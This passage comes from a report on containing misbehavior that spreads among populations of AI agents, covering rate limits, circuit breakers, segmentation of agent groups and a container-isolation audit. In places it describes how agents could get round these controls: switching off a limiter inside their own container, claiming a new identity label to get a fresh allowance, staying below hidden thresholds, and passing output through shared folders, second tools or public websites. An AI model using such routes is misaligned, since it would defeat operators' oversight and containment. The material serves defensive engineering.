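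On the provider's traffic, this combination identified 11 of the 12 infected machines, while the throttle identified 5. The credits restricted only machines that the test had also flagged. But the combination raised more alarms than the throttle about machines without worms. Of these machines, 17 were running file-sharing programs, and 3 of the other 6 were sending email.

Zhou and colleagues recommend counting repeated failures to reach one address as a single failure, because a mail program may retry a broken server every minute. They also recommend counting a connection attempt as failed if it is never accepted, because many firewalls block the messages that report a failure.

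For an AI agent, a failed contact might be a message to a recipient that doesn't exist, a request for a missing file or a refused login. An agent probing its network for a way to reach other agents would probably produce many failed contacts, but one that sends a bad plan to a colleague would produce none. Schechter and colleagues recognized the same gap in their method, which is unlikely to catch a worm that spreads to machines its host has already contacted.

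### From computers to agents

None of the agent experiments discussed so far measured how a message-rate limit affects the spread of misbehavior, and there may be no published test of this. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of LLM agents in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defenses, and the main open problems concerned containment. The *AgentWorm* projection for lower contact rates is a calculation rather than an experimental result. The case for throttling agents therefore rests on models of spread and on experience with computer worms.

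An operator who wants to try a virus throttle on agents must first decide what counts as a new recipient. For direct messages, it could be any agent that the sender hasn't written to recently. But operators often start a fresh agent for each task, and if each one counts as new, an orchestrator can set off the alarm during normal work. Counting all workers in one role as a single recipient avoids this, but it lets an orchestrator reach a hundred of them without delay. On a shared board or in a shared file, the closest equivalent to a new recipient is a first-time reader, so the limiter has to delay reading as well as posting.

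Orchestrators resemble the crawlers and notification services that HP found hard to throttle. Exempting orchestrators would be risky, because a hub can spread a fault to every other agent, as happened with the outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' star-shaped systems. A separate limit for each role would be safer. Similarly, in *Containment of Network Worms via Per-Process Rate-Limiting*, Zeng, Hu and colleagues criticized limiters that set one threshold for a whole computer and proposed limiting each running program separately. If agents on the same computer or account shared one limit, a busy agent could use up the others' allowance.

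Instant messaging is the closest precedent for messages between acquaintances. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* analyzed users' real contact lists and found that malware would spread more slowly and reach fewer users than an earlier forecast suggested. Throttling would reduce the malware's effects much further, and the messaging server could apply the throttle fairly easily.

The server is also a good place for an agent throttle, because the agent must not be able to change the limiter. The HP team worried that a virus could switch off a throttle on the machine it infected, as the Bugbear virus had done with other security software. An agent that can run commands in its container might also switch off a limiter there. Schechter and colleagues add that an infected machine must not be able to impersonate others. A gateway outside the container should therefore identify each agent by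 its credentials, not by a name in the message. One gateway can cover every agent, which avoids the partial protection that failed in the Nimda test, but only if all channels pass through it. Containers on a shared network, like those that Wu and colleagues tested, could exchange data without using the gateway.

The operator must also choose whether to delay excess messages or reject them. Delay does less harm when the limiter catches legitimate messages, and it holds messages in a queue where the operator can inspect or quarantine them, but they can go out of date while they wait. If the limiter rejects a message, the agent finds out immediately and can reschedule its work, but it may also keep retrying or look for another route.

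Corrections need a separate, unthrottled route. If 50 agents have to be told to discard a bad plan, a throttle would treat the burst of messages as an outbreak and delay them when speed matters most. Only the operator should be able to send messages on this route, since an affected agent could misuse it.

### One message to a colleague

The analogy between worms and agents is weakest in the number of contacts each needs to spread. If 0.4% of random attempts succeed, a worm needs 250 on average to reach a single web server, which may not be vulnerable. At an adoption rate of 0.6, an agent needs fewer than two exposures on average to affect another agent. The virus throttle works because a scanning worm has to make many attempts, but a harmful plan can spread between agents with only a few.

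In a small team, the throttle might never delay anything. Each agent in Xie and colleagues' five-agent teams had at most four others to write to, and each in Papadopoulos and colleagues' six-agent coding teams had five. HP's list of five recent recipients would have room for all of an agent's teammates, so the codeword or the ideology could have reached the whole team without any message entering the queue.

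The settings for a larger population would have to be much stricter than HP's. The HP team's email throttle allowed one new recipient every ten minutes, or six an hour. At the adoption and recovery rates in the earlier example, this throttle would leave R at 3.

A plain cap may work better than a virus throttle against some attacks. The attack in *AgentWorm*, for example, relied partly on repeated attempts. A virus throttle lets repeat messages through, while a token bucket counts every message toward its cap.

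A rate limit also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one permitted action. Deleting a database can use one token, just as checking the time does. In the calendar example, the faulty traffic is identical to the normal traffic in volume, timing and recipients, so Balthrop and colleagues' condition is not met.

Throttling is more promising when the misbehavior generates traffic, such as when an agent copies an instruction to everyone it can reach, gets stuck in a loop, or starts helpers that start more helpers. A limit can then slow the spread while someone investigates, although an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

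### Limits in current agent software

Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes token buckets whose size depends on an agent's privileges. By default, an untrusted agent's bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at 5 a second, while a standard agent's holds 40 and refills at 20 a second. A separate limiter for web requests uses one bucket per agent and another that all agents share. It rejects excess requests with a message giving the wait time, and can warn an agent that has used 80% of its allowance.

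Those defaults can stop a runaway loop from overloading a service, but they are far too high to slow contagion. Even an untrusted agent could make about 18,000 calls in an hour. Operators can lower the limits, but the buckets count calls to new recipients the same as any others. A group of agents can also use up the shared bucket and block everyone else. In the tutorial's example settings, the shared bucket refills at 100 tokens a second and each agent may use 10, so ten agents running at full speed could leave none for the rest.

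The web limiter reads the agent's identity from a label in the request. Unless something else verifies that label, an agent that can write its own label could claim a new name and get a full bucket. The tutorial's sample code also shuts down an agent that exceeds its limit if it has more than ten rejections on record, however far apart they were. A healthy agent that works in bursts could reach that number over a long session.

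GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents in response to events in a code repository, have limits aimed more directly at spread. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that the agents have read-only access and must submit a request to post a comment or start another workflow. A separate system checks the request and carries it out, so the agent doesn't control the limiter.

By default, a run can assign work to only one other agent and start only one other workflow. GitHub warns of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After five generations, there would be 364 runs including the first, compared with six if each run had only one successor. If each successor has a 90% chance of adopting a bad plan from the run before it, the plan affects ten runs on average before the chain ends. If an operator raises the cap to two, R rises to 1.8 and the spread can grow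 exponentially.

GitHub also imposes delays that users can't turn off, of ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow starts. These delays smooth out bursts but are too short for a person to notice a problem and step in. An operator can allow time for that by requiring human approval before one workflow starts another. An optional limit on how often each person can trigger workflows exempts everyone with write access by default, so it mainly restricts outsiders.

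Another rule stops issues and comments posted by a workflow from triggering further workflows, which prevents the most obvious loops. But the posts stay in the repository, and an agent started later for another reason may still read them.

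## Circuit breakers on shared tools

A circuit breaker leaves normal traffic alone, unlike a rate limit. Software engineers use breakers to stop requests to a failing service and give it time to recover. An operator can put one in front of any tool that agents share, such as a database, message board or payment service.

### Closed, open and half-open

The names come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit lets current through. A breaker is therefore *closed* when agents can use the tool and *open* when they can't. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the guide to a Java library, describes three states, with these default settings:

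1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker records the results of the last 100. If at least 50% of them failed, it opens.
2. **Open.** The breaker refuses every call for 60 seconds.
3. **Half-open.** The next call after the wait starts a test. The breaker lets ten calls through and refuses all others until those ten have finished. If at least half of them fail, it opens again. Otherwise it closes.

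The breaker also needs a minimum number of recorded calls, 100 by default, before it can open. Without that minimum, one failure in the first two calls could cut off access to a tool.

Suppose agents make two calls a second to a database that fails completely from 10:00:00 to 10:02:00. By 10:00:25, 50 of the last 100 calls have failed and the breaker opens. At 10:01:25 it starts letting ten test calls through. They all fail, so at about 10:01:30 it opens for another minute. The next ten test calls start at 10:02:30 and succeed, so by 10:02:35 the agents have full access again. The breaker cuts the number of calls reaching the failing database from 240 to 60, but the agents wait an extra half-minute after the database recovers.

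The same settings would be far too slow for a tool that agents call once a minute, because 50 failures would take 50 minutes. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses quicker settings for coding agents that share one connection to a language model. Its breaker measures errors over 20 requests, opens if 50% fail, waits ten seconds and then makes a single test call. In the database example, it would open after five seconds. But a single test call is a weak check. If 80% of calls still fail, it would wrongly restore access to the tool one time in five. If the breaker instead made ten test calls and restored access only when more than half succeeded, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

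A breaker can't stop a burst of simultaneous calls, because it receives the result of a call only when the call ends. If 20 agents call a tool at the same moment, all 20 calls go through.

### Signals for a tool that works as designed

A tool may work perfectly while agents misuse it. In the calendar example, the lamps carried out the workers' commands correctly, so a breaker that counted errors would have stayed closed while three rooms went dark. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly argues that breakers work well for temporary infrastructure failures but don't detect when an agent has picked the wrong tool or is using outdated information.

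A breaker meant to catch misuse needs a different signal, and each candidate has gaps:

| Signal | What it misses | What sets it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Call volume | Harm that takes only a few calls | Busy periods |
| Denied requests | Harm within an agent's permissions | An expired password or a wrong setting |
| Identical actions by many agents | The same harm in different forms | An orchestrator that gives many workers the same job |
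| Spending | Cheap actions, such as deleting files | Long but legitimate tasks |
| A content monitor | Plausible bad data, such as a wrong meeting time | Harmless text that resembles an attack |

Identical actions are a useful signal because they can reveal a common cause as well as contagion. If 30 agents start deleting the same folder, the operator can shut off the tool first and find out later whether the agents influenced one another.

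Spending limits work best when set for each agent separately, because a breaker on total spending would stop careful agents along with wasteful ones. Agyemang and colleagues give each agent a budget of tokens (the units of text that models process). The system warns the agent at 85% of its budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it.

A content monitor comes closest to measuring the misbehavior itself, but its errors add up on a busy tool. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones, on a tool that handles 10,000 calls a day. If the breaker checks calls in batches of 100 and opens at three flags, it will shut the tool by mistake about eight times a day. Raising the threshold to five flags cuts that to about once every three days. But about six harmful calls, rather than three, would then reach the tool before the breaker opened, unless the monitor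 also blocks each call it flags.

A circuit breaker that trips only after several bad calls lets the first ones through. That is acceptable when someone can correct the errors, as with wrong calendar entries, but irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

An operator can choose thresholds by watching normal traffic first. Resilience4j has a metrics-only state for this, in which the breaker records every call but never opens.

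### How much to shut off

A breaker can block one agent, one credential (the account that agents log in with), one kind of action or the whole tool. Suppose 40 agents share a database, and each makes 24 reads and 6 writes an hour. Five of them pick up a bad plan and start writing wrong records. They belong to a team of ten that shares one credential. The other 35 agents normally make 1,050 calls an hour, and the table shows how many of those calls each kind of breaker would block:

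| What the breaker blocks | Unaffected agents' calls lost per hour | Who could still write wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| The five affected agents | 0 | Any agent that adopts the plan later |
| Writes with the team's credential | 30 (3%) | Agents outside the team |
| Everything with the team's credential | 150 (14%) | Agents outside the team |
| All writes | 210 (20%) | Nobody |
| The whole database | 1,050 (100%) | Nobody |

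Shutting down the whole database stops five times as much healthy work as blocking all writes, and it prevents no additional wrong records. Zhan and colleagues also stopped healthy work when they blocked every smart-home command.

If the bad plan spreads through the tool itself, such as a shared board, the operator would also have to block reads or remove the bad entries.

To use a narrow breaker, the operator needs to know which agent made each call. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identity instead of a shared credential. In the database example, that would let the operator block the five affected agents without blocking the rest of their team.

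A breaker can also count failed calls across all agents while blocking only the action that is causing trouble. The multi-agent system in *MANTA* (2026) instead counts and blocks separately for each agent. After three failures in a row with the same tool, or two with a search tool, an agent stops using tools for that stage of its work while the others carry on. This keeps one agent's chance failures from stopping the team, but if a non-search tool is broken, 40 agents will make 120 failed calls before they have all stopped. A breaker that pooled its counts across agents would detect the fault much sooner.

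The damage can extend to agents that never call the tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026) modeled an organization with 17 agents, some of which depended on others' output. When one agent failed and the breaker blocked everything downstream, six more agents stopped, though only two of them took input directly from the failed agent.

Agents that lose a tool often keep working and produce worse results. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, made tools fail while single agents worked on 25 tasks, using two open models and three agent frameworks. Most of the faults they drew on were permanent error messages, which resemble a breaker's refusals. The agents still finished 93% of the 450 runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only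 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory. If other agents treat such results as complete, a breaker meant to contain one error could spread new ones. The results of any run that lost a tool should therefore carry a label saying so.

### Retries that multiply the load

Software often retries refused calls. If the program that connects an agent to a tool retries each request three times, and the agent repeats its request three times, one intended call becomes 16. With 50 agents, that makes 800 calls to a tool that is already failing.

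Agyemang and colleagues designed *HiveMind* after three of 11 coding agents sharing one connection to a model failed partway through their work in April 2026. The service could have handled all 11 in turn, but not at once. When agents retry independently after hitting a limit, their retries can arrive together and hit it again, which engineers call a thundering herd.

The standard remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay. In *HiveMind*, the wait before retry *k*, counting from zero, is

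d(k) = min(d_max, d_base·2^k + random(0, d_base))

With a base delay of one second, the first retry comes after one to two seconds, the next after two to three, then four to five, up to a maximum. Each delay includes a random part no longer than the base delay, so the base has to suit the number of agents. If 100 agents fail together, a one-second base puts all their first retries within the same second, while a 30-second base spreads them out to about three a second. *HiveMind* also sends every retry through one shared gate that limits how many requests run at the same time. That limit halves after an error and rises slowly when the service responds quickly, so a recovering service doesn't get the whole backlog at once.

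Agyemang and colleagues tested these parts on simulated agents and a simulated service. With all the parts switched on, none of the 11 agents failed. Seven failed without the shared retries, and one failed without the part that contains the breaker and adjusts the limit. A difference of one agent is too small to show that the breaker helped, especially since the paper's main results give an 18% failure rate for the full system in the same scenario. The test covered only overload, not misuse.

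### Agents that look for another route

An agent that can't use one tool may try to finish its task with another. Iannillo and colleagues found that this depended on the framework. One framework made a new plan after each failure and usually switched to a different tool. The other two stopped using tools and answered without them more often than they tried again.

Some developers deliberately build systems that work around unavailable tools. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that does this automatically. It also suggests that an agent could warn others when a payment service is down, so that they switch before their own requests fail. That helps in an outage, but if an operator has shut off the payment service because agents were misusing it, the same warning would send every agent to a second payment service that the breaker doesn't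 cover.

The refusal message should therefore distinguish an outage from misuse. *HiveMind*'s breaker replies that the service is unavailable and gives a time to try again, which suits an outage but would encourage a misbehaving agent to resume its misuse. After misuse, a better message would tell the agent that the operator has blocked the action, and instruct it not to retry or use another tool for the same purpose, but to save its work and report the task as unfinished. The message need not reveal the threshold, and Reid and colleagues advise keeping thresholds hidden so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

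An agent may ignore the message, so the block also has to cover other routes to the same resource. If agents can write to a database through both an approved tool and a command line, a breaker on the tool leaves the command line open. Withdrawing the agents' permission to write to the database blocks both.

### Reopening after misuse

Automatic reopening makes sense after an outage, because the test calls show whether the tool has recovered. After misuse, they would show only that the tool works, which was already known. Test calls also have real effects, so ten test calls to a payment service could result in ten payments.

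A person should therefore approve restoring access to the tool. Resilience4j supports this with a forced-open state, in which the breaker refuses all calls until someone changes its state or resets it. The breaker records no calls in this state, so an operator has to log the refusals separately to see which agents keep trying.

Before approving reopening the tool, the operator needs to know that the affected agents have stopped and that no bad plan is waiting in a queue or a shared file. The tool can then reopen in stages, for example with reads first and writes for one team at a time. This takes attention, and Reid and colleagues warn that people who face constant approval requests start to approve them by reflex. Breakers that trip on ordinary outages should therefore reopen on their own, so that approval requests stay rare enough for operators to review them properly.

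### Official guidance

Reid and colleagues recommend breakers at two levels. For a single agent or a group working on one job, they suggest hard limits on the rate of actions, total resource use and the frequency of tool calls. For a resource shared by agents from many organizations, they suggest responses that become stricter as total use rises, from rate limits to pausing the whole system. They compare these to the breakers that halt trading on stock markets.

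They offer the measures as options that could work in principle and acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set. They give no test results to support their advice on breakers, but recommend that organizations run their own tests by making tools and agents fail on purpose and measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. They also say that no single operator can fix the lack of an agreed way to halt agents across several companies' platforms, and that it is unclear whether an operator who triggered such a halt would have legal protection.

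OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance, lists cascading failures among the ten main risks for applications built on agents. According to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, the recommended measures are isolation, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing multistep plans before deployment. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends placing a breaker between the planning agent and the agents that carry out its plan. In the calendar example, a breaker there could have protected all three rooms at once if some signal had flagged the plan.

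OWASP drew on more than 100 experts for its list, so the advice reflects broad professional opinion. Neither company's summary of the entry cites a test of how well circuit breakers contain a spreading failure, and PointGuard AI sells circuit breakers.

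## Dividing agent populations into separate groups

Segmentation sets in advance which agents can exchange output, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after it has measured a problem. The operator divides the agents into groups with no connections between them, so a bad output can spread only within the group where it starts.

### Twenty groups of fifty

A thousand agents that can all reach one another form 499,500 pairs. If an operator divides them into 20 closed groups of 50, only 24,500 of those pairs, about 5%, can still communicate. A failure that starts with one agent can then affect at most 50 agents.

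The division makes little difference at first. The table uses the same rates as the earlier example, with six exposures an hour from each affected agent, an adoption rate of 0.25 and no recovery. It assumes that agents in closed groups communicate as much as before, but only within their own group.

| Hours | Affected in one population of 1,000 | Affected with closed groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
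| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 288 | 45 |
| 8 | 994 | 50 |

A rate limit, by contrast, slows the spread from the start but doesn't limit how many agents are eventually affected. The two measures work well together. With a cap of one exposure an hour and no groups, 288 agents are affected after 24 hours, and adding closed groups reduces that to about 45.

Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, worked out the ceiling for a sparse random network, where an outbreak misses some agents. If each affected agent affects R others on average, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S of the population, where

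S = 1 − exp(−R·S)

At R = 2, S is about 80%. Dividing the population into m equal closed groups lowers the share to S/m, which is 20% with four groups and 5% with 16. Simulations with 4,000 agents closely matched the formula.

The formula assumes that each agent has as many contacts as before, all now inside its group. An operator who deletes the links between groups without replacing them can do better. Splitting a random network in two this way removes about half of each agent's links, so R falls from 2 to 1 and large outbreaks stop.

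The ceiling applies to each starting point. If an attacker plants the same bad output in all 20 groups, the division gives no protection.

### A few links between groups

If agents are divided into 20 isolated groups of 50, a failure that starts in one group can reach at most 50 agents. One link between two groups raises that limit to 100, and 19 well-placed links are enough to connect all 20 groups. How far a failure spreads then depends on how often bad output crosses those links.

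Epidemiologists face the same problem with households, where infection spreads more easily within homes than between them. They use a group-level reproduction number, R\*, the average number of other households that one affected household infects. *The impact of household structure on disease-induced herd immunity* explains that when there are many households, an outbreak can spread widely among them only if R\* is above 1.

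For agents, a simple version is

R\* = n·x·a

where n is the group size, x is the average number of outsiders that each affected agent exposes during the outbreak, and a is the adoption rate. It assumes that a failure eventually reaches everyone in an affected group. Suppose that x is 0.1, so that ten affected agents expose one outsider between them, and that the adoption rate is again 0.25.

| Group size | Ceiling if groups are closed | R\* with leaks | Agents affected with leaks |
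|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 13 on average |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 on average |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 | About 370 if the outbreak takes off |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | About 890 if the outbreak takes off |

The last two figures are rough because the method works best with many groups, but they show why group size matters so much when boundaries leak. A large group has more members to affect, and each affected member could spread the failure outside the group. *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households* describes the same effect in people, with large households amplifying an infection.

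A single shared service can do more damage than scattered links. If all 20 groups read one message board, a bad post exposes every agent, and at an adoption rate of 0.25 it affects about 12 agents in each group. The chance that a given group has no affected agents is less than one in a million. According to a calculation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a forum that reaches every agent puts even the most resistant model tested above the outbreak threshold when there are more than ten agents.

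### The layers to divide

Agents that cannot reach each other over the network may still share an account or a folder. The operator therefore has to divide every layer that can carry output:

| Layer | How to divide it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Give each group its own network, or none | An agent starts a small service that other groups can read |
| Message broker (software that routes messages) | Deliver messages only within a group | An agent writes to any other agent by name |
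| Credentials | Give each group its own accounts | Two groups log in to one application and see each other's saved work |
| Storage and caches | Use separate folders for each run, task and attempt | One agent reads or overwrites another's files |
| Memory | Give each group its own memory store | An agent looks something up and finds another group's bad entry |

Nagaraj and Lee modeled what happens when an operator divides only some of the layers through which a failure can spread. These layers are technical links, such as a shared tool, and messages that persuade another agent to act. If the technical links alone have an R of 0.8, a failure dies out. If messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. If messages alone have an R of 1.5, an outbreak that takes off reaches at least 58% of the agents, however many pieces the operator divides the network into. The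 totals depend on the assumption that an agent persuaded by a message then spreads the failure through both layers.

Jing and colleagues found mature benchmarks for attacks through user input and web pages, but less systematic work on isolating agents from one another and recovering from corrupted shared memory. They suggest that partitioned memory and separate privileges may be more durable defenses than general filters on what agents read.

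### The Tencent audit

An operator may think agents are separated when they are not. The open path between mini-SWE-agent's containers came to light in an audit by Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The audit's 14 deployment cases, from 15 code repositories, included agents for coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and business software. The researchers traced the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five tests on selected channels and barriers. The table sets mini-SWE-agent beside the other most relevant cases:

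| Set-up | Intended separation | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on one default network | Three fresh markers passed from one container to another |
| Harbor | A separate network for each session | The sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request timed out |
| Inspect | Containers with no network | The code turns networking off |
| WebArena family | Separate browsers, but shared applications and accounts | The code leaves a possible channel through saved data |
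| SWE-bench Pro scoring | Separate result files in a shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's work |
| τ-bench retail | Fresh data for each trial | Two trials had independent data |

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the containers had no shared folder, and the receiver could not read the file until the sender made it available, so the markers must have crossed the network. The receiving container could still run commands locally with its network off, so closing this channel does not have to stop work that stays on one machine.

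The researchers chose their cases deliberately, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all systems have such gaps. They also didn't test cloud services, which some published launch instructions use to run the agents. An operator therefore can't tell from a benchmark's name whether its agents are separated. The researchers recommend testing each deployment by writing a fresh marker in one run and trying to read it from another, both while the runs overlap and after the first has ended.

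The gap in mini-SWE-agent comes from a default in Docker, which runs its containers. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, new containers join one default network unless the operator chooses another, which lets unrelated containers communicate. Containers on separate custom networks can reach each other only through ports that someone has opened.

Custom networks still leave two routes between groups. A container attached to two networks can reach both, so an agent inside it could carry output from one group to another. Containers on separate networks can also reach the internet by default, so agents in different groups could communicate through a public website. Turning networking off closes both, but it also stops agents from downloading anything. In an emergency, an operator can disconnect a running container from a custom network, but has to stop and recreate a container to remove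 it from the default network.

### Between open and closed

Many agents need some contact with others. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a set of states that an owner can choose for each agent. Four of them restrict contact in clearly different ways:

| State | Can it pick up a failure from other agents? | Can it pass one on? | Possible use |
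|---|---|---|---|
| Receive-only | Yes | No | A suspect agent that still needs corrections |
| Send-only | No | Yes | A trusted agent that issues corrections |
| Allowlist | From listed agents | To listed agents | Everyday work with known partners |
| Fully isolated | No | No | An agent under investigation |

In Yang's other states, an agent can contact any agent, only agents with the same owner, or only upstream sources. A fully isolated agent can still do its local work and communicate with its owner.

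An agent can relay a failure only if it can both receive and send messages. Making it receive-only or send-only prevents this and disrupts its work less than isolating it. An operator could apply the same restriction to whole groups. If a research group can send results to a payments group but receives nothing back, a failure in payments cannot reach research. The payments group would still need protection from bad research results.

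In Yang's design, the message broker and the network rules enforce these states, so an agent can't change its own. The states work only if they cover every layer, because a "receive-only" agent that can write to a shared folder can still pass on a failure. Yang proposed the design but did not build or test it.

### How layout affects shared habits

Segmentation is one way to change a network's layout. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested how layout in general affects the spread of a convention, a habit that agents share because others follow it. Their results are relevant to misbehavior that agents come to treat as normal, such as skipping a check.

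The researchers simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing a naming game. In each turn, two connected agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five turns. To keep costs down, the researchers used tables instead of running a live model for every choice. The tables gave the probability that each of four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) would choose each word after any sequence of recent turns.

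The researchers compared a fully connected population with three sparser layouts. The first had a few highly connected agents, or hubs, and an average of about nine links per agent. The second spread links more evenly, with an average of about five per agent. In the third, every agent had exactly four links. They used 11 pairs of words and usually ran each combination 1,000 times.

For three of the four models, agents took longer to reach consensus in sparser networks. QwQ agents slowed the most. With four links each, they took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in a fully connected population, depending on the words. With 16 links each, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. An operator who wants to slow the spread of a habit by removing links may therefore have to remove nearly all of them. Llama was the exception, and its agents agreed faster in sparse networks for some words.

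Sparse layouts did not always prevent agreement. With one pair of words, large Llama populations never reached consensus when fully connected, but always did in the two most even layouts as long as agents kept the same neighbors throughout. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every turn, consensus never formed.

The researchers then measured how many committed agents, which always use the other word, it takes to overturn an established convention. The table gives the median share needed in a population of 10,000:

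| Position of the committed agents | Layout with hubs | More even layout |
|---|---|---|
| Most-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

An attacker who controls the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who controls agents chosen at random. Protecting hubs is therefore more useful than protecting the same number of ordinary agents, at least where connections are spread very unevenly.

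Reducing the number of links made a convention easier to overturn among Phi-4 agents but harder among Llama agents. For Phi-4, the share of randomly placed agents needed to overturn the more popular word was 29% in a fully connected population but only 13% with four links per agent. For Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%. An operator can't assume that a layout will resist a persistent minority just because it slows the spread.

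None of the layouts consisted of closed groups, so the study doesn't directly test segmentation. The game is also much simpler than real work. Agents in it can switch words back and forth, whereas one exposure to a harmful plan may be enough for an agent to take an irreversible action.

### Files that people carry

People can undo a careful division by copying a file from one group to another. In the document-sharing experiment described earlier, the assistants couldn't message each other, but a malicious goal still spread because people asked them to work on shared files.

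The formula for R\* implies that a little copying between groups is enough for R\* to reach 1. At an adoption rate of 0.25, this happens once an affected group causes four exposures in other groups. At a rate of 0.9, which is within the range for the planted goal in that experiment, just over one exposure is enough.

An operator can let people copy files between groups through an approved route that is easy to use, records the origin of each file and holds files from any group under investigation. This is better than banning all copying, which would probably lead people to use private email or chat, where the operator can't see what they transfer. With an approved route, the operator can also count transfers and make the groups smaller if there are too many transfers.

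### Hubs and gateways

Separating agents can make them less useful, because the best-connected agents are often the most useful. An orchestrator can't do its job if it can't reach its workers, and a search agent that serves the whole company saves each group from running its own. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets an agent do its task. Containment can also make an agent more useful. In the paper's example, OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, can work without constant approval because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

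An operator can give each group its own orchestrator and connect the groups through a gateway that checks everything passing between them. Wu and colleagues recommend labeling each item with its sender and how far to trust it, separating observations from instructions, and requiring new permission before the recipient takes an important action. Checking the sender's identity isn't enough, because a known agent may be affected.

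A gateway can contain an outbreak even if it lets some bad output through. In the example with groups of 50 and R\* of 1.25, a gateway that stops 80% of bad output lowers R\* to 0.25. An outbreak then affects about 67 agents on average. Without the gateway, it could reach several hundred.

Some bad output will look normal to any gateway. A meeting set for the wrong hour fits the expected format, and the committed agents in Passaro and colleagues' study overturned conventions just by repeating an ordinary word. For facts such as meeting times, the gateway could check a second source. The gateway should be simple software where possible, because a language-model agent in that role reads output from every group, and a failure that affects it can reach them all.

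### Faults that start in every group

Segmentation does not protect against a cause that is already present in every group. If all 1,000 agents run on a model with the same defect, all 20 groups will have that defect. Closed groups can still help with diagnosis, because if the same error appears in several of them at once, the operator has good reason to look for a shared cause or a hidden channel before assuming ordinary contagion.

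Nagaraj and Lee show why adding more agents doesn't reduce the harm per agent from such a fault. In their example, a shared fault has a 3% chance of occurring. The average harm per agent is 0.18 units overall but 0.75 units in the worst 5% of cases, and that second figure stays about the same however many agents there are. Lowering the share of agents exposed to the fault does reduce it.

Dividing agents into groups allows a staged rollout, in which the operator gives a new model, prompt or tool to one group first. Suppose an update makes 2% of the remaining healthy agents fail each hour. If all 1,000 agents get it at once, about 380 will have failed after a day. If one group of 50 gets it first, about 19 will have failed, and the operator will have had plenty of warning before updating the rest. Yang's design allows for this by letting each owner decide when to accept an update.

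A staged rollout can miss rare faults. If an update makes each agent fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour, a day's trial with 50 agents has only an 11% chance of producing a failure. Once the full population had the update, it would have two or three failures a day. A trial can also miss a fault triggered by outside events, such as the alarming headlines in the simulated stock market, if those events don't occur until every group has the update. Running different models in different groups gives some protection against these faults, though different models often make the same mistakes.

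## Cutting links after an alert

Segmentation limits how far a failure can spread before anyone notices it. After an alert, an operator can also cut links inside a group, but by then other agents may have read the bad output. The operator therefore has to decide how much to stop.

Suppose an alert flags the planner in the calendar example, which has told three workers to prepare their rooms for the wrong time. The operator could:

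- block the faulty plan, so that no other agent can read it
- sever the planner's outgoing links, so that it can't send anything else
- stop the planner's whole team
- stop every task that could depend on the planner's output
- block every outside action, such as a lamp command, whichever agent requests it

Blocking the plan or cutting the planner's links doesn't stop workers that have already read the plan. Stopping everything downstream, or every action, stops those workers but also stops agents doing unrelated work. Stopping the team is enough only if the fault hasn't spread beyond it.

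A fault can spread before an alert, as it did in the smart-home service that Zhan and colleagues tested, where an assistant followed a planner's corrupted lamp schedule. By the late alert, 15 seconds into the assistant's work, 15 of the service's 81 tasks had used the schedule, either directly or through the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. Seven wrong lamp commands had already gone out. Another 13 could still be prevented, and the first of those was due 7.6 seconds after the alert.

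Canceling queued commands would have achieved little. In seven other test workflows, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable at the late alert. The other 75 would have come from tasks that hadn't run yet.

### Severing a flagged agent's links

G-Safeguard is a program that decides after each round of conversation which agents to cut off. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *G-Safeguard*, it works in four steps:

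1. It converts each agent's messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. It draws a map of the team, with the agents as points and their messages to one another as links.
3. A graph neural network, a model designed for such maps, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it hears from. It then estimates the probability that the agent is under attack.
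4. Before the next round, G-Safeguard removes every outgoing link of the agents it has flagged. They can still receive messages.

The program therefore picks agents rather than individual links. It learns to recognize them from conversations in which the researchers have labeled the attackers.

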